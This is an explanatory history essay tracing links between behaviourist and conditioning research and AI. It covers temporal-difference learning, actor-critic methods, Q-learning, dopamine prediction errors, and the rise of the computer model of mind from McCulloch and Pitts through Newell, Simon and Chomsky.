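The rules of Widrow and Hoff and of Rescorla and Wagner need a correct answer for the unit that is learning. A network with several layers also has hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, and no trainer knows what those should produce. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, works out an error for each hidden unit from the errors of the units it feeds. Suppose a hidden unit has a connection of weight 0.8 to an output that is 0.5 too low, and one of weight 0.5 to an output that is 0.2 too high. Raising the hidden unit's activity would improve the low output and worsen the high one, so its error is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, times a factor for how sensitive the unit is to its own inputs. Each weight leading into the unit then changes by the learning rate times this error times the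 input, as in Widrow and Hoff's rule, and the calculation moves back to the layer before. This extension to many layers came from calculus, not from any finding about conditioning. Barto and his colleagues had been training multilayer networks by reinforcement before backpropagation came out. In the Communications of the ACM interview *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Barto concedes that backpropagation is "much faster", though he doubts that many people find it biologically plausible.

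### Klopf's hedonistic neurons

In the 1970s, Harry Klopf complained about machine learning that error correction alone does not tell an animal what to do. An animal that predicts a puff of air perfectly, for example, still has to respond to it. He also objected to the idea of homeostasis, then dominant in biology, which holds that living things act to keep their internal conditions steady. Klopf thought that they act to get as much as possible of what they seek, and he applied this to single nerve cells. Barto told Communications of the ACM that this seemed "kind of a crazy idea" when most people treated neurons as logic gates.

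In Klopf's theory, signals that excite a neuron also serve as rewards, and signals that inhibit it serve as punishments. Suppose that a neuron fires because signals arrive at synapses A and B, while synapse C is quiet. A and B then become "eligible" for change for some time. If more excitation reaches the neuron during that time, A and B grow stronger, and the neuron will fire more readily when the same signals come again. If more inhibition reaches it, they grow weaker. C does not change, because it had no part in the firing. Klopf expected a synapse to stay eligible for about as long as the consequences of firing usually take to return to the neuron, whether through the brain or through the outside world. The draining capacitors in Minsky's SNARC had played a role similar to eligibility.

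Klopf's theory sounds less strange when compared with the behaviour of a bacterium. Sutton and Barto give the example of *Escherichia coli*, which mostly keeps swimming in the same direction while the concentration of a useful chemical is rising, but more often tumbles and heads off in a random new direction when it is falling, and so drifts towards food. A single cell can therefore seek and avoid things without a nervous system. The bacterium probably does not learn, however, whereas the neurons in Klopf's theory store the results of past attempts in their synapses.

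Barto and Sutton kept the emphasis on maximising, the idea of eligibility and Klopf's conviction that the facts of animal learning mattered to AI, but they simplified the rest. Their eligibility trace fades by a fixed fraction at each step. If it loses a fifth each time, a synapse that was active three steps ago is about half as open to change as one that is active now (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). They also sent a separate training signal to every unit in the network, whereas Klopf had wanted each neuron to find its rewards among its own inputs, with no central source of training. Klopf's theory did not contain the formula for which Sutton became known, and Sutton and Barto judged it further from that formula than Samuel's checkers program had been.

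### The temporal-difference error

Rescorla and Wagner's formula treats a trial as one event, so it cannot represent what happens within a trial. It also fails to predict a result of Pavlov's. His assistant trained a dog to salivate at a metronome, then repeatedly showed it a black square just before the metronome sounded, without giving any food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. According to the formula, the square should have gained no strength, because without food the outcome was 0. If the square and the metronome count as cues on the same trial, the square should have acquired a negative strength.

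From 1978 Sutton worked on rules that learn from changes between one prediction and the next. Suppose that V stands for a prediction of all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount γ (gamma) is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes at the next step, as 0.9 if it comes a step later and as 0.81 a step after that. The total that V is meant to predict is

$$ G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots $$

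Everything after the first term is γ times the same total as it stands one step later, so

$$ G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1} $$

Correct predictions must fit together in the same way. On average, the prediction now has to equal the next reward plus γ times the next prediction. Before learning is complete there will be a gap between the two, and this gap is the temporal-difference error:

$$ \delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now}) $$

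The learner corrects V(now) by adding a fraction of δ to it.

Suppose a builder tells a couple that their kitchen will take 10 weeks, and after one week says there are 12 weeks to go. Without discounting, the error in the original estimate is 1 + 12 − 10 = 3 weeks. The couple can correct it at once instead of waiting for the kitchen to be finished, although the 12 weeks may also be wrong. Temporal-difference learning has the same strength and weakness, because it treats a later guess as if it were the truth. The method works because the last guess in a sequence is compared with a real outcome, and corrections then pass back to earlier guesses. If the discount factor γ is 0, the later guess drops out and the error is the outcome minus the prediction, as in Rescorla and Wagner's model.

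In one example, an animal sees a cue, waits through a delay and then gets a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 1, and all the values start at 0. Because the cue comes at unpredictable moments, the time before the cue keeps a value of 0.

| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the delay begins | Error when the reward comes | Value of the cue afterwards | Value of the delay afterwards |
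|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first trial, only the reward produces an error, and half of that error is added to the delay's value. On the second trial, the delay starts with a value of 0.5 and the cue with 0, so the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and the cue gains 0.25. No reward has arrived yet, so the cue gains value only because the delay that follows it has value. After many trials, the reward produces no error and the cue produces an error of 1.

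Psychologists already called this secondary reinforcement, and the influence here clearly ran from psychology to AI. Barto told Communications of the ACM that the algorithm rests on animal learning theory, "where predictors of reward act as reward themselves". The formula also accounts for Pavlov's black square. When the metronome follows the square, V(next) is high, so the square gains value even though there is no food. But the metronome now comes without food too, so its value falls. This fits the difficulty experimenters have had in building longer chains of such cues.

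Influence soon ran the other way too. Sutton and Barto's 1981 model of conditioning implied that blocking should break down if the new cue begins earlier than the old one, because the new cue then predicts the arrival of the old cue, which no other cue has predicted. Sutton and Barto report that Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham found this effect in rabbits in 1987. This finding is better evidence for the model than blocking itself, since the prediction came before the experiment.

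Ian Witten had published such a rule before Sutton and Barto did. His 1977 paper, which they came across in 1981, proposed the simplest form of temporal-difference learning as part of a controller that adapts to its surroundings. His work grew out of STeLLA, a trial-and-error learning machine that John Andreae had built in the 1960s. Sutton reached the rule through the psychology of conditioning, but there was evidently more than one way to arrive at it.

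### The actor and the critic

In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson, another of Barto's students, combined temporal-difference learning with trial and error. They reused Michie and Chambers's pole-balancing task, with its single penalty for failure. Their program has an actor, which chooses whether to push the cart left or right, partly at random, and a critic, which predicts how much penalty lies ahead. They borrowed the word "critic" from Widrow's "learning with a critic".

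Suppose the penalty is −1 and the critic's prediction for the pole's present position is −0.2. The actor pushes left, the pole tilts further, and the prediction for the new position is −0.6. With no discounting, the error is 0 + (−0.6) − (−0.2) = −0.4. The program makes a left push less likely in the earlier position and lowers the critic's prediction for that position. If the next push brings the prediction up to −0.3, the error is +0.3, and that push becomes more likely. The actor gets an error signal after every push, even though the pole has not fallen, which largely removes the delay that had made the task hard.

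The program uses the same error in two ways. In the critic, it uses the error to improve a prediction, so the error shrinks towards zero as the critic improves. In the actor, it uses the error as a reward, so actions that lead to positive errors become more frequent. The critic's eligibility traces therefore record only which inputs were active, while the actor's also record what the actor did, so that the program credits only actions it took.

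Sutton and Barto compare the critic's learning to classical conditioning and the actor's to the law of effect. The 1983 program needs both kinds of learning, and each supports the other. Of all the early systems, it is perhaps the most clearly descended from behaviourist research, because its designers had read that research and based the program on it.

But its mathematical justification came from elsewhere. In a short memoir, *Reinforcement Learning: some history*, Chris Watkins, then a researcher at Philips in England, recalls interrupting a speaker at a machine learning workshop in 1987 to ask about animal learning. The speaker replied, "Oh that's all been done," but Sutton liked the question and gave Watkins a copy of the 1983 paper during the coffee break. Watkins read it repeatedly on the flight home. He could not connect the algorithm with any theory he knew, and he compares it to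 "a new small island" that had risen from the sea on its own.

He found a theory for it in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming, a method that Richard Bellman had developed in the 1950s for planning sequences of decisions. Bellman's method also computes the value of a situation from the next reward and the value of the next situation. But it requires the planner to know beforehand how likely each action is to lead to each result. Watkins saw that a learner without this knowledge could approximate the same calculation from experience, one step at a time. His doctoral thesis of 1989 presented Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each situation:

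$$ \delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\text{next}, a') - Q(\text{now}, a) $$

The maximum is the value of the best action available at the next step. A program that has learned these values can choose the action with the highest value, so it needs no separate actor. Control engineering had contributed the theory of why such learning should work, and Barto recalls that this connection surprised him most at the time. Samuel and Bellman both did their main work in the 1950s, but he has found no sign that either knew of the other's work.

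### What dopamine neurons do

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells release to influence other cells. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive electrical stimulation in certain parts of the brain. Later research showed that stimulating the most effective places excited dopamine pathways, and many scientists concluded that dopamine neurons signal reward.

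Recordings from monkeys in Wolfram Schultz's laboratory complicated this view. In a 1990 experiment, a monkey reached into a covered box that sometimes held food on a wire. Many dopamine neurons fired a burst when the monkey touched food but not when it touched the bare wire, so the neurons were not responding to the movement. In a 1992 study, monkeys pressed a lever after a light came on to get a drop of apple juice. At first the neurons responded to the juice, but with practice many responded to the light instead. The researchers then gave the same monkeys two levers and added an earlier light that showed which lever would work. The response moved again, to this new light, which came a second before the signal to reach.

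Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, set three conditions side by side:

* When juice came without warning, the neurons fired a burst at the juice.
* When juice followed a cue that the monkey had learned, they fired a burst at the cue and did not respond to the juice.
* When the cue came but the juice did not, they fired a burst at the cue, and then their firing fell below its normal rate at about the time when the juice should have come.

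No outside signal marked the moment of the missing juice, so the monkey's brain must have been keeping time.

The temporal-difference error behaves in the same way. In the worked example, it is 1 at the reward on the first trial, and after long training it is 1 at the cue and 0 at the reward. If the trained animal gets no reward, the error when the reward was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A neuron that signalled reward itself would respond to the juice every time. Rescorla and Wagner's error would explain why the neurons did not respond to juice the monkey expected, and why their firing dropped when the juice failed to come, but it is defined only at the end of a trial, so it cannot explain the burst at the cue.

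Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) had stated the hypothesis explicitly a year earlier. They had to assume, among other things, that the neurons' normal firing rate represents an error of zero, because a neuron cannot represent a negative error with a negative firing rate. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Montague recalls that journals rejected the paper seven times before it was published.

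At this step, AI influenced neuroscience. Sutton had published the algorithm before Schultz's key experiments, and Barto stresses that its designers knew nothing about how dopamine neurons behave. He takes this "unplanned correspondence" as a sign that the algorithm captures something important about the brain. It probably does, but the match is a little less surprising than it sounds. Sutton and Barto had shaped their early models to fit how animals behave in conditioning experiments, and Schultz was recording from animals that were learning to associate cues with juice. If the models were roughly right about the behaviour, there was a fair chance that the brain would contain some quantity like the prediction error.

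### Tests and objections

Recordings show only that dopamine activity rises and falls with the error, and the activity might have no effect on learning. Researchers can now test this with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on. Sutton and Barto describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used this technique to study Kamin's blocking effect in rats. One cue already predicted the reward, so the rats should have learned little about a second cue. But when the researchers triggered a burst of dopamine activity at the time of the reward, the rats did learn about it. In terms of the blocking example, the laser replaced an error of about 0.06 with a large one. Artificial bursts also kept rats responding after the reward had stopped, when they would normally have given up.

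This is strong evidence that dopamine bursts drive learning in rats. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that it does not show that natural bursts have the precise size and timing of a temporal-difference error. The result also does not carry over to all animals. In fruit flies, activating one group of dopamine neurons taught the flies to avoid things, as an electric shock would.

Timing is another problem for the theory. If juice arrives earlier than usual, the simplest version implies a burst when it arrives and then a drop at the usual time, because juice is still predicted then. Schultz and a colleague reported in 1998 that monkeys' dopamine neurons show the burst but not the drop. One explanation offered by the theory's defenders is that the arrival of the juice cancels the brain's internal countdown. This is plausible, since a monkey that has had its juice has little reason to expect more.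 But nobody knows exactly how the brain represents the time since a cue, so theorists can choose a representation that fits the data, and a single mismatch of this kind can hardly refute the theory.

The structure of the brain offers some support for an actor and a critic. A dopamine neuron makes roughly 500,000 contacts with other cells, so it can send one signal to many places at once. Its targets include the upper and lower parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions and process rewards. Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv suggested in 2008 that the upper part works as the actor and the lower part as the critic. That division now looks too simple. When researchers inactivate one area of the upper striatum in rats, the animals rely less on habit, which fits the theory. When they inactivate a neighbouring area, the animals instead lose some of their ability to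 act on what they know about the results of their actions, an ability the 1983 program never had.

Klopf's idea that single neurons follow the law of effect has regained some support. Experiments on connections in the striatum have found that a lasting change occurs only if dopamine arrives within a limited time after one cell has helped to make another fire. The connection seems to stay open to change in the meantime, much as Klopf supposed. Barto also cites a 2018 study in which researchers triggered dopamine activity in mice whenever a group of neurons produced a chosen pattern, and the pattern became more frequent. He considers Klopf's idea a leading explanation of this result, but not the only one.

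In 2019 Barto wrote that scientists almost universally accepted that bursts of dopamine activity convey errors in the prediction of reward, but he wrote only that these "might be" temporal-difference errors. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, also calls the general theory well established, but he cites several studies that challenge the simple version. These studies have led some researchers to propose that dopamine also conveys errors about other things, such as movement or how much an event stands out. Different groups of dopamine neurons also respond differently, so describing the dopamine signal as a single number sent to the whole brain is at best an approximation.

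Neuroscientists have gone back to machine learning for a better model. Jensen describes work from 2020 proposing that the brain uses a form of distributional reinforcement learning. If a cue leads to no juice half the time and ten drops the other half, an ordinary temporal-difference learner comes to predict the average, five drops, even though that amount never arrives. A distributional learner keeps a range of predictions, some high and some low, so it retains the information that the reward varies. On this account, dopamine neurons differ partly because they correct different predictions.

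## How the computer became a model of thinking

In 1943, the year Clark Hull published his main book on conditioning, the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts proposed a theory of nerve cells in which reward played no part. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), they assumed that a neuron either fires or stays silent, that it fires when a fixed number of its inputs are active together, and that a single inhibitory input can stop it. They ignored all delays except those at the junctions between cells, and they treated the wiring as permanent.

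Suppose that neurons A and B each have one connection to neuron C, which needs two active inputs to fire:

| A fires | B fires | Active inputs to C | C fires one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | no |
| yes | no | 1 | no |
| no | yes | 1 | no |
| yes | yes | 2 | yes |

Neuron C represents "and" because it fires only when A and B are both active. If it needed only one active input, it would represent "or". With that lower threshold and an inhibitory connection from B, it would fire for "A but not B". Engineers call such devices logic gates. McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of them can represent any combination of "and", "or" and "not", except those that would require a neuron to fire when nothing has stimulated it.

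McCulloch and Pitts tried the method on an illusion. A person feels warmth if a cold object touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. In their network, a "warmth" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. A "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. A brief touch makes the cold receptor fire once, at step 1, so the warmth neuron fires at step 4 and the cold neuron never fires. If the object stays on the skin, the cold neuron fires from step 3 onwards and the warmth neuron never fires. Nobody had found these neurons in a body, and McCulloch and Pitts acknowledged that other wiring could produce the same illusion. They wrote that, in general, nobody can work out a unique network from a sample of behaviour. They took this as a reason to study the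 nerves, though a behaviourist might take it as a reason to study only behaviour.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that animals learn. They showed that a network with fixed connections and extra loops could, in theory, replace one whose connections change, but neither considered this an explanation of learning. They also remarked that a network with a tape to read and write on could compute exactly what a Turing machine can, the idealised computer Alan Turing described in 1936. Their boldest conclusion was that in psychology of every school, behaviouristic or not, "the fundamental relations are those of two-valued logic". This doesn't follow, because a neuron's firing isn't a thought about anything merely because being on or off resembles being true or false.

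Two years later, the mathematician John von Neumann used these idealised neurons to design a computer. His *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* set out the basic plan of most later machines, which fetch coded instructions from a fast internal store. According to Communications of the ACM, the draft's only citation was to McCulloch and Pitts. *Conjoined Twins*, the magazine's history of early AI and computer science, reports that von Neumann called the machine's logic gates "neurons", its main parts "organs" and its store "memory". This vocabulary let him describe what each part had to do without deciding what to build it from.

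Engineers took the word "memory" from people and applied it to machines, although other words were available. As West and Travis (1991) point out in *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence*, Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, had called its parts a "mill" and a "store". Shortly after engineers adopted "memory", psychologists began to explain human memory by comparing it with a computer's. Von Neumann himself came to doubt the comparison. In lectures he was still writing when he died, he argued that real neurons combine digital and analogue processes and are not equivalent to switches.

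### Dartmouth and MIT in 1956

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of research at Dartmouth College on "artificial intelligence", a name McCarthy had chosen. They proposed to work from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. Even a behaviourist could have accepted this conjecture, since it did not require the machine to go through the same steps as a person.

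The proposal was also more modest than some earlier claims. Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant Brains* (1949) had called any device a mechanical brain if it handled information and controlled the order of its own operations. The book included instructions for building one from two light bulbs, some relays and two paper-tape readers. The founders of AI reserved the word "thinking" for tasks that computers did badly. Herbert Simon, who had first learned about computers from Berkeley's book, held that a machine was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll.

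The Dartmouth meeting disappointed McCarthy. Most people there kept to the ideas they had brought, and Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell had brought the most. That January, Simon had told his students at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine," though the machine then existed only on paper.

They presented it again in September, at a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where George Miller and Noam Chomsky also spoke. Miller, a psychologist, spoke about how people store information. Someone who hears the digits 101000111010 once will probably forget some of them. But someone who has learned to read each group of three as a single number (101 as 5, 000 as 0, 111 as 7 and 010 as 2) only has to remember 5072. Miller called such units "chunks", and he found that people can hold about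 seven of them for a short time. In *The Rise of Cognitive Science in the 20th Century*, Figdor treats this as one of the findings that led psychologists to study what happens inside the mind, which behaviourists had treated as a black box, because what people remember depends on what they do with the stimulus. The finding was also hard to explain with information theory, because by Shannon's measure each digit from 0 to 7 carries three times as much information as a binary digit, yet people can remember nearly as many of them.

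Chomsky's paper compared three kinds of grammar. The simplest works like a machine with a fixed number of internal states, which produces each word according to its current state. In the sentence "If Ann says that either Ben or Carl is lying, then Dora is wrong," the word "if" requires a later "then", and inside that pair "either" requires an "or". English grammar sets no limit to such nesting, so when the nesting is deep enough, a machine with a fixed number of states cannot record every pair still to be completed. Chomsky concluded that a grammar needs rules that build phrases inside phrases, and further rules that relate whole sentences to each other. His argument also counted against any theory that treats each word as merely a response to the few words before it.

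None of these papers set out a general theory of the mind as a computer. In hindsight, Miller dated the birth of cognitive science to the symposium's second day, 11 September.

### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

Newell and Simon's program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs in elementary logic. Their 1956 paper, *The Logic Theory Machine*, only specified the program. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) reported what happened when it ran on a computer. Newell and Simon wrote *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) with J. C. Shaw, who, like Newell, worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. That paper presented the program to psychologists as a theory of how people think.

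The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. One is that if p implies not-p, then not-p is true. A short proof starts from the axiom "(p or p) implies p". Replacing p with not-p gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" means the same as "p implies not-p". Replacing the first with the second gives the theorem.

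The hard part of finding a proof is knowing which axiom to start from and what to substitute. The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. To prove a statement B, it first checked whether a substitution would turn an axiom or earlier theorem into B. If not, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies B" and tried to prove A instead. Proving A might require proving something else, so the possibilities branched, and the program used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to avoid the unpromising branches.

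Newell and colleagues gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, in order. Once it had proved a theorem, it could use that theorem in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took up to five minutes, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. One proof was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. Figdor recounts that the program's makers tried to publish this result with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, but failed.

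They also tested how much the program depended on the theorems stored in its memory. With the earlier theorems available, it proved that p implies not-not-p in about ten seconds. When they removed those theorems, it failed. When they restored one as a hint, it found a proof after fifteen minutes, in three steps instead of one.

Hints helped the program, as they help people, and Newell and colleagues counted this as evidence that the program resembled people. It is weak evidence, because a hint will help almost any system that searches for a route from known results to a new one. They knew the standard objection that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process", which Thomas Ross had made about his own mechanical rat twenty years earlier. They answered that no other theory of thinking had been worked out in enough detail to solve such problems, apart from trying every possible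 proof in turn, which would have taken the computer hundreds or thousands of years. This is a good reason to take the program seriously as a candidate theory of thinking, but it cannot show that people use the same method. Newell and colleagues admitted that they had designed the program to prove theorems and had not fitted it to human data.

### The General Problem Solver and thinking aloud

Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), came closer to a test. It grew out of work in which Newell and colleagues were repeating earlier experiments on how people solved logic problems and changing their earlier program to predict in detail what people did.

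GPS compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked up a rule that could reduce it. For example, it might have to turn "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

1. R is on the wrong side of "and". A rule allows the two sides to change places, which gives "(if not-P then Q) and R".
2. The goal has "or" where this has "if ... then". Another rule turns "if not-P then Q" into "P or Q", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
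3. P and Q are in the wrong order, and swapping them gives "(Q or P) and R".

If a rule did not fit an expression, GPS set a new goal of changing the expression until the rule fitted. A man who wants to hang a picture does something similar when he finds he needs a hammer, remembers that it is in the garage and goes to look for the garage key. Newell and Simon called the method means-ends analysis.

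To compare GPS with people, they asked students to talk while working on problems of this kind, and set the transcript beside a printed record of the program's steps. In a comparison they published in 1961, one student and the program often chose the same goals and rules in the same order, but they also differed in places. At one point the student applied a rule to both halves of an expression at once, whereas the program dealt with one half at a time. He then decided that he should have changed only the left half and went back. GPS had no equivalent of this reconsideration.

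The method let psychologists test a theory at many points in a solution rather than only by its final answer. But one student's transcript on one problem is very little evidence, especially when researchers have shaped the program with such transcripts in mind. GPS was also less general than its name suggests. It could solve well-defined puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. But a programmer had to supply the relevant differences and rules for each kind of problem, and on harder problems the number of possibilities grew too fast for it to handle.

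### Chomsky against Skinner

In 1957 Skinner published *Verbal Behavior*, which extended operant conditioning to speech. A thirsty boy who says "water" and gets some is more likely to say it the next time he is thirsty. If he says "dog" when he sees a dog and his parents are pleased, he becomes more likely to say that too. Chomsky's 1959 review of the book became better known than the book itself.

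Chomsky argued that Skinner's terms lost their meaning outside the laboratory. An experimenter can specify the light that makes a pigeon peck before the pigeon pecks. But if a woman looked at a painting and said "Dutch", Skinner would say that some subtle property of the painting controlled her response. If she had said that it clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, he would have pointed to some other property. A psychologist who can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response can't use the stimulus to predict it. Chomsky made the same complaint about reinforcement, which in Skinner's book could include what people get from talking to themselves, or what a writer gets from readers who may not have been born yet. Leo Postman had found similar circular reasoning in the law of effect twelve years earlier.

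Chomsky also argued that children learn their language remarkably fast, without parents carefully rewarding each improvement, and come to understand and produce sentences they have never heard. Their mistakes also follow rules. A girl who says "goed" is probably not repeating an adult. Figdor sums this up as the "poverty of the stimulus", Chomsky's later name for the argument that what children hear is not enough to account for what they can say, and that something inside them must therefore make up the difference.

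The best-known behaviourist reply, by the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale, did not appear until 1970. He pointed out that Skinner had offered a hypothesis, based on principles that worked in the laboratory, and that Chomsky had called it empty without showing that it was false. Much of the review attacked doctrines that Skinner did not hold, such as the idea that every reward works by reducing a drive like hunger. Skinner had never claimed that the painting alone controls what someone says about it. In his account, the woman's remark also depends on who is with her, what they have just been discussing and what followed when she made such remarks before. She might say "Dutch" to an art student and mention the wallpaper to her husband.

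MacCorquodale was right that Skinner allowed for many causes. But a theory with many causes is harder to test unless someone can measure them in advance, and nobody could do that for ordinary conversation. Evidence about children published the same year favoured Chomsky. The psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that parents tended to approve of what their children said when it was true, even if it was ungrammatical. When a small girl said of her mother, "He a girl," the mother agreed. This does not rule out every kind of feedback, since parents may still teach grammar in subtler ways, for instance by failing to understand a garbled sentence. Chomsky's position also had a gap, because his review did not work out how a child arrives at a grammar.

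### What cognitive psychology kept

Behaviourism was less dominant, and its decline less complete, than the usual story of a cognitive revolution suggests. Figdor notes that behaviourism in its radical form never took hold in developmental, social or clinical psychology, and was not dominant outside the United States. Research on conditioning also continued. Leon Kamin reported blocking nine years after Chomsky's review, and Rescorla and Wagner published their formula four years after that, so some of the behaviourist tradition's most useful contributions to AI came after its supposed defeat.

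The new psychologists kept the rule that evidence must be public. Newell and colleagues described a program as a "predictor of behavior" and required that anyone be able to deduce from it exactly what an observer would see. They defended their transcripts on the same grounds, writing that thinking aloud is "just as truly behavior as is circling the correct answer" on a test. They distinguished it from introspection, in which subjects theorise about their own minds. If a student says "now I'll try swapping these", two psychologists can read the same transcript and check whether the program tried a swap at that point. Newell and colleagues acknowledged that any conclusion about the student's other mental processes is still an inference from his words.

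The computer model of thinking differed from Skinner's behaviourism in what it allowed between stimulus and response. Skinner had objected that if an expectation is used to explain behaviour, the expectation needs explaining too. A program meets this objection because a known physical mechanism can carry out each of its basic operations, so the explanation does not end in another mental term. Hull had wanted much the same kind of explanation when he planned his machines in the 1930s.

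Behaviourism also influenced what psychologists chose to study. Ulric Neisser's textbook *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), often regarded as the new field's founding text, had six chapters on vision, four on hearing and one short chapter on higher thought.

### What the computer model assumed

The computer of the 1950s supplied a picture of the mind based on four main assumptions. Modern neural networks mostly do without three of them but still rely on the fourth.

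| Assumption | In the computer model of mind | In a modern neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete symbols | The mind stores separate symbols and changes them by explicit rules. | Words go in and come out as separate items, but the units in between hold graded numbers. |
| A central processor | One control unit carries out instructions in order. | Many units work at once, and none of them directs the others. |
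| Separate memory stores | Information waits at an address until the processor fetches it. | Most of what the network has learned is spread over the same weights that do the computing. |
| Software independent of hardware | The same program can run on a brain or on a machine. | The same weights can run on different chips. |

Newell and colleagues made symbols and memories part of their theory but expressly set aside the question of what physical structures hold them. The assumption of a central processor owed more to engineering. Von Neumann's design traded some flexibility for efficiency. It was meant to stop at the first error so that engineers could find the fault, whereas a brain works around its faults. Figdor warns against treating such choices as limits on what computation can explain, since Turing's theory did not require them. Psychologists also had a practical reason to separate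 software from hardware. They could not measure brain activity in any detail during mental tasks until suitable equipment became widely available in the 1990s.

Several words from the computer model of mind remained in use after the model declined. "Encoding" once described what Miller's subjects did when they turned twelve digits into four, and engineers now use it for turning text into lists of numbers. The name of the long short-term memory network of 1997 combines two terms from psychology, and the network keeps a running record as it processes a sequence.

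The meaning of "attention" changed the most. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent suggested in 1958 that a filter admits only part of what reaches the senses, because people cannot process it all. In a language model, attention is a weighted average. When the model processes "she" in "Maria thanked the nurse because she had helped", it might give a weight of 0.8 to the numbers that stand for "nurse", 0.1 to those for "Maria", and divide the remaining 0.1 among those for the other words. Researchers in machine translation introduced the method in 2014 to remove a bottleneck in their networks, which had been compressing each sentence, however long, into a list of numbers of fixed length.

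### Is computation only a metaphor?

West and Travis argue that the comparison of mind and computer became doctrine without justification. A scientific metaphor normally explains something unfamiliar by something familiar, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system. As researchers learn more, they find either that the likeness goes deeper than they thought or that it fails. The early computer was unfamiliar, so people explained it with words for the mind. By the late 1950s engineers understood computers well, and psychologists began to explain the mind with words for computers. Because the same words now described both, the two seemed alike from the start. Human memory and computer memory match partly because von Neumann called the machine's store "memory", and not because anyone discovered a likeness between them.

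West and Travis coined the term "paraphor" for a metaphor so common that its users forget it is one until somebody challenges them. They quote a 1985 AI textbook which says the field's "central dogma" is that what the brain does is, at some level, a kind of computation. In their view, when critics listed differences between brains and computers, defenders retreated to abstractions. They described minds and machines as two examples of a "physical symbol system", a description with so few features that there was little in it for critics to show didn't match.

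They thought the doctrine created practical problems. If thinking means manipulating internal symbols, a machine needs a symbolic copy of every part of the world it deals with, and has to search that copy fast enough to act. They blamed this requirement for AI's long struggle with search and knowledge representation. They pointed out that a follower of Skinner would face neither problem, because in Skinner's view the situation itself evokes the response. But a Skinnerian would still have to explain how an animal recognises the situation. They also suggested alternatives, including neural networks and a view of the brain as a gland that works through hormones.

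The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had already defended the literal claim that thinking is computation. He argued that someone who uses it as a metaphor can always appeal to some unspecified likeness, whereas someone who means it literally has to accept whatever follows from it. West and Travis granted part of this, but replied that it is a mistake to take a metaphor literally when it is accepted because of repetition rather than evidence.

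Miłkowski (2018), in *From Computer Metaphor to Computational Modeling*, accepts that much early work was metaphorical. His example is J. Z. Young, a British biologist who in the 1960s described the octopus brain as a computer with memory units. Young drew boxes and arrows to show how taste and pain might change an octopus's readiness to attack, but he never turned them into a working simulation, so they gave no precise predictions that an experiment could refute.

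Miłkowski contrasts this with Spaun, a large simulated brain that Chris Eliasmith and colleagues described in 2012. It consists of model neurons that signal to each other with brief pulses, and one of its tasks is to repeat a list of numbers. People remember the first and last items on a list best, and so does Spaun. On one rapid version of the task, 17 of 22 human averages fell within the range the researchers expected from 40 runs of the model. The advantage of first and last items appeared only when they ran the simulation, because individual neurons reached their limits when they had to represent too much at once. The researchers had not put that advantage into the equations. The model also predicts how firing patterns in one region at the front of the brain should change during the task, which neuroscientists can check.

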